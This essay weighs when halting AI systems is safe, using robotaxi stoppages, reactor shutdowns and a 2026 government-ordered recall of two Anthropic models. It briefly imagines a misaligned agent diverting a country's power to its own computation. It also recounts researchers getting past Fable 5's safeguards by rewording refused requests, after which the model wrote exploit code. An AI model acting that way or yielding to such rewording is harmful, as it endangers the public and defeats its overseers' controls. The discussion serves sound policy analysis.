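# When halting frontier AI is not the safe default in a crisis

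## What makes a halt safe or unsafe

Frontier AI is the industry's name for its most powerful general-purpose models, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a handful of other companies train and offer to the public, to selected customers or to their own staff. Halting one can mean stopping its training, switching off a finished model that people already use, or suspending a line of research, for a few days or for good. Halts became a practical matter in 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and that the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

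Halting an AI system in a crisis is sometimes the cautious choice, but it has consequences of its own. Whether it reduces the danger depends on the situation after the system stops and on what everyone else does next.

### Halts that people choose and halts that nobody chooses

Usually somebody decides on a halt, such as a manager who stops a run after reading an alarming test result. A rule can also stop a system when nobody has decided anything. The *default* is whatever happens if nobody with authority decides before the deadline, and whoever writes the rule can set it to "keep running" or "stop". In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports a design that defaults to "stop". Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested building a keep-alive signal into each data-center chip, which would run only if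 a message from the authorities arrived every minute. Train brakes have long worked on the same principle. Air pressure holds them off, so the train stops if a hose splits.

A halt by default is based on less information than any other kind. Whoever wrote the rule did so weeks or years earlier, knowing nothing about the particular alarm. The halt begins when no instruction arrives, which can happen because the official on call is asleep, the message went to the wrong address, two executives disagree, or an outage has cut the line. Few of these causes have any bearing on whether the model is dangerous. Under a keep-alive scheme, a network failure would stop the chips just as surely as a deliberate order, possibly when somebody most needed them. People who choose a halt may also have to act before they know everything, as Hall points out, but they can at least look at the evidence, call a colleague,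 or switch off only one function.

A *safe default* is therefore the default with the lowest expected harm, given how little anyone knows when it takes effect, and it need not be a halt.

There is still a good case for automatic halts, because people often fail to stop when the choice is theirs. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of a Boston-area escalator in February 2026 with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button; he died ten days later. Pilots on an unstable approach must break off the landing and go around, yet they do so in only about 3% of cases. Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, no stop occurred. But the database collects harms, so it would include few needless halts that prevented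 nothing, and we can't use the 80% figure to estimate how often stopping would have been a mistake.

Needless stops hurt people. An escalator's emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw riders off their feet, so for years Washington's transit authority avoided publicizing its stop buttons, fearing that pranksters would press them. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

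### When the stopped state is safe

A stamping press is no longer dangerous once it stops moving, but abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the operators wanted to avoid, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed sequence. Even when a court halts an operation that puts workers in imminent danger, American workplace law allows the shutdown to proceed "in a safe and orderly manner". The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", though Perez complains that the Act leaves open what would count as a safe state.

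A nuclear reactor can stay dangerous long after it stops. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the core keeps giving off heat as it decays. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is roughly 7% of the earlier power level, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, so a reactor that ran at 1,000 megawatts still produces about 70. The heat falls to about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day, but it remains significant for weeks or months. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task II.E.3* therefore describes always having a means of removing decay heat as a basic tenet of reactor safety.

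In March 2011, the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan lost the cooling they still needed after shutting down. The *Accident Review* by TEPCO, which ran the plant, says the three operating reactors shut down safely when the earthquake struck, with every control rod in place. Outside power was lost, but diesel generators started and the emergency system kept the cores cool until the tsunami flooded the generators and the seawater pumps. The cores then overheated and the fuel melted, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found in its 2015 report, and hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings. The disaster came from the loss of cooling, not from the shutdown, which left the reactors with far less heat to shed than they would have had at full power.

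An airliner at cruising altitude has no safe stopped state. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a US Federal Aviation Administration circular advising manufacturers on system design, tells designers to assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. Such a failure should not prevent "continued safe flight and landing". The circular calls this "fail-safe" design, a term that many other engineers reserve for systems that stop when something fails.

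Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found the vocabulary in such disorder that they rebuilt it. They start from the safe state, one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, and then ask what the system does when a given fault occurs:

- A *fail-safe* system gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it remains safe.
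- A *fail-operational* system remains safe and goes on providing its function at full performance.
- A *fail-degraded* system remains safe and goes on at reduced performance, like a car that limps home slowly after an engine fault.
- A *fail-unsafe* system cannot maintain a safe state.

Their worked example is a car with purely electronic steering, in which two motors push on the same rack. If motor A develops a fault and stops exerting force, as designed, it has failed safe, but whether the car has failed safe depends on motor B. If motor B can supply all the force that steering requires, the car is fail-operational. If it can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the car is fail-degraded. If it can supply none, the driver cannot steer, even though motor A stopped safely. Engineers can judge whether a stopped state is safe only by considering the systems around it, and the same applies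 to a driverless car that halts in the road.

Like the press, a language model by itself holds no heat or pressure, and its servers do nothing without power. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) takes a similar view of systems confined to data centers, and argues that authorities may need to be able to shut AI down quickly, for instance when a malicious actor is using it for a large-scale cyberattack.

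The difficulty lies with whatever has to take over the model's work once it stops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an off switch helps only if people can interrupt the danger without creating a greater one, which becomes harder as essential services come to rely on the system. The forum essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, prompted by a question from British Foreign Office officials, compares such systems to banks that are "too big to fail" and expects collateral damage to be the most immediate obstacle to unplugging AI. It recommends either avoiding dependence on unproven systems or planning in advance how to relieve the harm of shutting them down. Such planning means keeping a *fallback*, which may be a weaker model, an earlier version or a manual procedure.

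A fallback also matters when the halt is plainly right. Perez imagines a misaligned AI agent that controls a country's energy allocation and diverts power to its own computation, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Even after the agent is stopped, the plants stay down for days and the population is still short of drinking water. A halted agent can also leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions in transit to other machines, which somebody has to find and cancel.

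### The break-even comparison

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for precautions: take the umbrella if the chance of rain times the damage from getting wet exceeds the bother of carrying it. An umbrella, though, works. A halt may not, so the comparison needs one more term. Let

- p be the probability that continuing leads to the harm in question,
- H be the size of that harm,
- a be the *share averted*, the part of the expected harm that a halt would actually prevent,
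- C be the cost of halting, which somebody pays whether or not the danger was real.

Continuing has an expected cost of p × H. Halting leaves the part of the harm that the halt fails to prevent, p × (1 − a) × H, and adds C. Subtract one from the other and a halt is better when

p × a × H > C

or, put as a threshold, when p is greater than C / (a × H).

The break-even probability depends heavily on how much of the harm a halt would prevent. In an invented example, a halt costs 50 million dollars and the harm would come to 10 billion. If the halt would prevent all of the harm, the break-even probability is 0.5%. If it would prevent only a fifth, because most of the danger would reach people by another route, the break-even probability rises to 2.5%. The table adds the result when the actual probability is 1%.

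| Share averted (a) | Break-even probability | Expected harm prevented at p = 1% | Net benefit of halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 100 million | +50 million |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 20 million | −30 million |
| 0 | none | 0 | −50 million |
| −0.1 | none | −10 million | −60 million |

When a is zero, a halt is not justified however likely disaster is, and when a is negative, the halt increases the harm. With these numbers, a positive share below 0.5% is also too small, because the halt would lose money even if disaster were certain.

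People who hold that a dangerous system should stop whatever depends on it can accept this arithmetic and keep their conclusion, because they think H is enormous. If H is 10 trillion dollars, again an invented figure, a halt that prevents only a fifth of the harm is worth its cost at a probability of one in 40,000. Lost revenue and broken services are tiny by comparison. I think the dispute has to be about the share of harm averted. If that share is zero, the halt prevents nothing however large H is, and if it is negative, a large H becomes a reason not to halt.

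For a default, p is the probability of harm given only that nobody answered in time. If one unanswered alarm in a thousand concerned a real danger, an automatic halt in the first example would prevent at most 10 million dollars of expected harm, at a cost of 50 million. If the harm were ten times larger, at 100 billion, the automatic halt would be the better default. The choice of default can therefore depend as much on the false-alarm rate as on the size of the catastrophe.

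The formula also omits the value of time to learn. A two-day pause may let investigators find out whether an alarm was real, which is useful even if it wasn't. The formula omits the effects of waiting, too. For an AI that has spread beyond data centers, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* raises the possibility of shutting down parts of the electrical grid, and expresses doubt that a shutdown would be feasible at all. A late halt may therefore be far more disruptive than an early one and prevent less harm, which is the best argument for acting on thin evidence.

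The formula also doesn't distinguish reversible from irreversible harm, so ten billion dollars of damage counts the same whether or not a country can repair it. Someone worried about extinction may prefer to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin in decision theory. Maximin favors a halt if the halt removes the worst outcome. But if another developer could still cause the same catastrophe, the worst outcome is possible with or without the halt, and the halt only adds its own harm.

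Finally, the calculation counts everyone's losses, but whoever decides on a halt may weigh only their own. Suppose the developer in the first example pays the whole 50 million cost of halting but would bear only a tenth of the 10 billion loss from a disaster. Its break-even probability is then 5% instead of 0.5%, so it will keep running the system at some levels of risk where the public would prefer a halt. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned" for using a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but pays nothing for an outage has the opposite bias and will tend to halt too readily.

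### Three kinds of decision, and how a halt does harm

Decisions about halting differ depending on what stops. *Training* is the computation that produces or improves a model, before or between releases. *Deployment* means making a model available to the public, to selected customers or within the developer. *Escalation* means passing a warning or a decision to someone with more authority, inside or outside the company. The default matters most directly in escalation, because the rule has to settle whether the system keeps running, stops, or runs with some abilities switched off until someone answers the warning.

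A halt can do harm because other people depend on the system. This dependence mostly raises C, which a good fallback lowers again. It is most obvious in deployment, where customers may have built the model into their own work, whereas a model still in its first training run has no customers yet.

Rivals may also carry on. A *unilateral* halt, by one developer or country alone, removes only that party's contribution to the danger. The share of the danger averted falls toward zero as rivals' systems become equally capable, and it can drop below zero if the developer that stops was the more careful one. *Open-weight* models make the problem worse because their parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run them and the developer cannot shut them down. A *coordinated* halt keeps the share averted higher because rivals also stop, either together or each on condition that the others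 do.

A halt may also weaken defenders more than attackers. Security teams use AI models to find and fix software flaws and to investigate intrusions, and attackers can use the same abilities. When a halt takes a model away from both, the effect depends on which side has the better substitute. If attackers can switch to another model while defenders go back to working by hand, a halt meant to prevent break-ins leads to more of them.

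## Driverless cars that stopped in the road

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over when its software cannot determine what to do, so the company that runs it has to decide in advance how the car will respond. Usually the car stops and asks a remote worker for help. Engineers call this fallback stopped state a *minimal risk condition*, a term from SAE J3016, which defines the vocabulary of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading, because it means only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. By that definition, a car stopped in a live traffic lane can qualify.

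Fail-operational design keeps a car going after a part breaks, but it does little to help when no part has broken and the software cannot interpret the street.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The driverless-taxi company Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

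Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark junctions, adding to the jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

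The number of cars that stalled is uncertain. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, including ordinary waits in traffic, but gave the commission no count of distinct vehicles. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported these as "over 1500" stalled robotaxis. If only 829 cars were there, that figure is wrong and some cars must have stopped more than once. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

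Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". A hypothetical example shows how such a rule can fail later. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, who can each answer 120 requests an hour, or 2,400 in total. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, and the workers are idle two-thirds of the time. In a blackout, each moving car sends a request every six minutes. The queue grows until only 240 cars are moving, since their ten requests an hour add up to the 2,400 that the workers can answer. The other 560 cars stand still, and each request takes about 14 minutes. Workers who can easily handle unrelated requests are overwhelmed when a single cause prompts them all at once. The actual backlog was evidently much milder, but Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders cannot work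 out how close the system came to this outcome.

San Francisco's emergency and transport agencies described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit heading to an active fire. Stalled Waymos delayed city transit vehicles in seven recorded incidents, once for 41 minutes. Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours, but firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic.

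Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At the March hearing, Waymo also blamed the slow hotline on the surge in remote-assistance requests, so the backlog that left cars stopped in the road also delayed efforts to move them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the road.

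Nobody knows how much of the day's disruption the cars caused. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and SFMTA thinks its staff were too busy to record many others. It also says the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars.

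Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems started. Suspending service is also a halt, but it takes cars off the street in an orderly way, whereas a car that waits for an answer stays in the junction. Even an orderly halt took time, and most of the city's incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, while Waymo was still parking cars or recalling them in waves. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have to free particular cars before others can move.

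Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross with fewer requests. Part of the remedy for too many stops was therefore to let the cars make more decisions without remote help. Whether fewer stops justify fewer remote checks depends on how often the remote workers used to catch a mistake, a figure Waymo left out of its answer to the commission.

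### The Wuhan stoppage

A larger simultaneous stop followed in Wuhan, China, where robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stall in the roads at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026. The service's fleet there numbered more than 1,000, according to Caixin Global (2026), and a traffic police officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters report in The Express Tribune, 2026). Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of other vehicles running into the back of some of the stationary cars.

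凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. One passenger spent nearly two hours stuck on an elevated road. Baidu has not confirmed the cause. If the account is right, each car stopped because a message failed to arrive, although nothing on the road ahead of it had changed. That would make Wuhan a close real-world match for the keep-alive signal that Nitzberg proposed for data-center chips. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle lost communications or failed remote help using its own onboard system.

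Baidu then suspended the service throughout Wuhan and brought it back to parts of the city only after about four months, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reported that Chinese regulators had stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses. The regulators resumed authorizations in July.

Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that the designers of the "safe stop" may not have allowed for what a mass failure would do to traffic. In the break-even comparison, the harm from halting, C, grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Drivers can usually get around one stationary car. When a hundred stop on the ring roads, drivers may have no way around them, and the recovery crews are stuck in the same traffic. An engineer who tests one car at a time will measure only the small harm from a single stop and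 conclude, correctly for that car, that stopping is safe.

### The Cruise collision

The most serious case involved a car that stopped and then moved again. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, with the woman still underneath. Koopman pieced together the sequence from the investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

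| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph; its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
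| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Remote workers connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving.

Cruise explained in its recall filing with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, that the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases it chose to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the engineering consultancy Exponent identified three errors behind the choice that night: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. It had classified the collision as a minor side impact, after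 which it makes sense to clear the road.

A driverless car can also stop because it misreads its surroundings. According to Smart Cities Dive, Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its US cars in 2024 because they might brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or vehicle approached from behind, which made a collision more likely.

Koopman argues that a car should stay still after a collision until a remote worker has looked at the scene, even if this holds up traffic. He suspects that the designers were reacting to heavy public criticism of earlier Cruise cars that had stopped and blocked streets. If so, that criticism helped cause the car to move when it should have stayed still. His advice seems right when a person may be under the car, but it depends on the remote worker responding quickly. Cruise's staff connected in seconds that night, but during the San Francisco blackout, a car waiting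 for the same kind of help could have stood in the road for much longer.

### When stopping was right

The Cruise car's last stop probably spared the woman worse injuries. The software never recognized that she was trapped, and it slowed the car only because a wheel was slipping. Without that reaction, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. This is good evidence for crude automatic stops, which can work even when the software doesn't correctly understand the danger. The car's first emergency stop was also a response to something it hadn't identified, an object in its path that it treated as possibly a person, but it braked too late. It would have avoided the woman altogether if it had braked when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

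Continuing to drive with poor perception is also dangerous. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reported that Waymo took its cars off freeways across the United States in November 2026, after California barred them from freeways in the state. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones where crews were present, according to Faisal's *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (2026). The company and the regulators stopped only the freeway driving, and the cars still run on surface streets.

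The December blackout doesn't show that asking for confirmation was a mistake. A car that wrongly enters a dark junction can kill someone, while a car that waits usually delays other people by a few minutes. SFMTA listed many blockages that day but no collision at a dark signal. Its records were not meant for judging driverless cars, so this is only weak evidence that the caution worked. Waiting became seriously harmful mainly when the cars' requests for confirmation were no longer answered promptly.

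### What carries over to general-purpose models

A language model has no equivalent of pulling over to the roadside, but switching it off does not physically block an ambulance, as a stopped car can. Its developer can often replace it with an earlier version, while nobody can replace a car's driving software when the car is halfway across a junction.

Simultaneous stoppages are a bigger problem for AI models than for driverless cars. In San Francisco most cars kept moving for most of the day, but a developer that withdraws a model stops it for every customer at once. Those customers then all turn to the same fallbacks, whether a rival's model or their own staff, and each fallback may have only enough capacity for ordinary days. A hospital that has successfully practiced working without its AI system for an afternoon has tested its own procedures, but not what happens when every other hospital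 is calling the same support line.

An AI agent that acts on other systems can also stop in a bad place. If it is moving a company's records between databases, an abrupt halt may leave half of them in each. The closest equivalent to a roadside is a point where the agent has finished one step and saved its work but not begun the next. Developers have to build such points in advance, and an agent that has misread its situation may fail to stop at them, much as the Cruise car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

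The traffic cases are little help in deciding how to weigh a catastrophe. On a road, the harm that stopping prevents is usually a crash, and a late ambulance is a harm of similar size. If a model might help someone kill thousands of people, the same delay matters far less. Withdrawing such a model in stages would avoid a sudden rush on the fallbacks, but it would also keep the model running longer. If the model is already doing damage, those extra hours may do more harm than the rush would have.

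## The recall of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 all at once on the evening of June 12, 2026, because of a government order. Customers could still use its older models. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls the episode the first time the US government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

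| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches both models | The public | Vetted organizations |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both, and Anthropic switches them off | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts a list of organizations | Nobody | Over 100 US companies and agencies |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | Nobody until the next day | The same organizations |
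| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public | The same organizations, with others to follow |

### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and gave Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing. It had started that program in April so that vetted organizations could look for flaws in their own software and fix them before attackers found them. Members had used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, before they received Mythos 5.

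In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities as the strongest of any model. Models of this class can find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and carry out other stages of a break-in. To keep the public from using these abilities, Anthropic added *classifiers* to Fable 5. These are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

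Anthropic expected some people to get past the classifiers. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior. Testers in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief trial.

Senator Mark Warner made a widely repeated but misleading claim about Mythos. He said the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported a correction from The Economist's defense editor, who cited a US official as saying that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of an authorized exercise to test the security of internal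 networks. The correction changes the account of who was attacking and why, but not necessarily of how capable the model was.

### How the warning reached the cabinet

The immediate trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Anthropic then asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised the US government, to review the researchers' report, according to Fortune (2026).

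Moussouris described the work in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they reworded the request. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris regards all of this as ordinary defensive work, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

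According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the finding reached the cabinet partly by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been handling the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

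Other accounts make the recall look less accidental. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

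Officials had also distrusted Anthropic before the launch. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off its access when the government asked, according to a source close to the company. The Washington Post traced the conflict to this dispute, according to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. Gizmodo points out that Amazon's executive chairman owns the Post, which had some reason to play down Amazon's role. Still, Herrera and Nolan also relay the Post's report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the jailbreak prompted the order but was only part of its cause.

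### How an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Several cabinet-level officials joined the calls that day, and IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays a report that the arguments of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not persuade them. President Trump approved the decision, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarized in Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

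Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m. Lutnick had required the company to obtain a license before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026), but he had not ordered a shutdown.

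The last few words led to a worldwide shutdown. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, a *deemed export*. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Seattle as well as one in Paris, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately and a violation could bring criminal penalties, switching the models off for everyone was the only sure way to comply that evening.

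Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a license. It often sends such letters to firms that sell chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Kessler testified that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the rules did not require a review.

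The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a user who queries Fable 5 never sees its code or parameters. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model by training another one on its answers, so access amounts to a slow release. But the deemed export rules exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it. Lutnick's order also applied to Britons and Canadians, although the regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

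### The government's case

In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Officials gave further reasons outside the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then acted reluctantly. He denied any link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, though several critics suspected one.

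Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was or how the White House had learned of it, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter when discussing the jailbreak and the controls. The South Korean company may explain the suspicion. An official also told Axios that no other model surpassed the level Mythos had reached, and that models at or above that level should go through the administration so that national security agencies could strengthen their own defenses first.

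There is a serious argument for the recall even if the jailbreak was minor. Fable 5 gave an enormous public access to a model with unusually dangerous abilities, restricted only by software safeguards. When researchers get past part of those safeguards within two days, officials cannot immediately know whether the gap is isolated or the first of many. Anthropic itself had called models of this class too dangerous to release broadly without strong safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, remarked that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it.

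The timing also favored a halt. On June 12, three days after launch, few people could have come to depend on Fable 5, and each month of delay would have made a withdrawal more disruptive. People who think a dangerous system should be halted regardless of what depends on it were unlikely to see a much less disruptive time to do it.

Anthropic objected the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws exposed were minor, already known, and within reach of other public models without any jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard for recalls to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic also complained that it had received only verbal evidence. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent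 process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had approved the release, but Axios' source said only that it had not objected.

### How much danger the halt averted

Taking Fable 5 away from attackers prevented very little if they could do the same things with other models. During the shutdown, Anthropic tested this on models that the order did not restrict. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an exploit.

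Anthropic had an interest in this result. Moussouris reached a similar conclusion, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the other security specialists who backed the company were relying largely on its description and on their own knowledge of rival models. But anyone at Amazon or in the government could easily have checked the claim by running the same code through GPT-5.5. For the abilities that Amazon demonstrated, the share of harm averted was probably close to zero.

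But officials may have had a worse fear, that a universal jailbreak might let the public use Fable 5 to build complete attacks that run without human help. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could build such attacks. Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept" for a flaw, which is useful to both attackers and defenders. If somebody had found a universal jailbreak, no other public model could have replaced Fable 5, so a halt would have averted nearly all of the added harm while the halt lasted.

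The case for halting Fable 5 therefore depends on the probability of a wider jailbreak. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack using such a jailbreak would cause $20 billion of damage, and that a halt would cost $50 million and avert 90% of that damage. The halt would then break even if the probability of such an attack during the shutdown were about one in 360.

Amazon's finding should have raised the estimated chance of a wider jailbreak only a little. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into this margin. By the end of June it knew of no universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. However, the British institute's early progress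 suggests that a wider jailbreak was possible, and nobody could have ruled one out on the evening of June 12, so a short suspension of Fable 5 to investigate was defensible.

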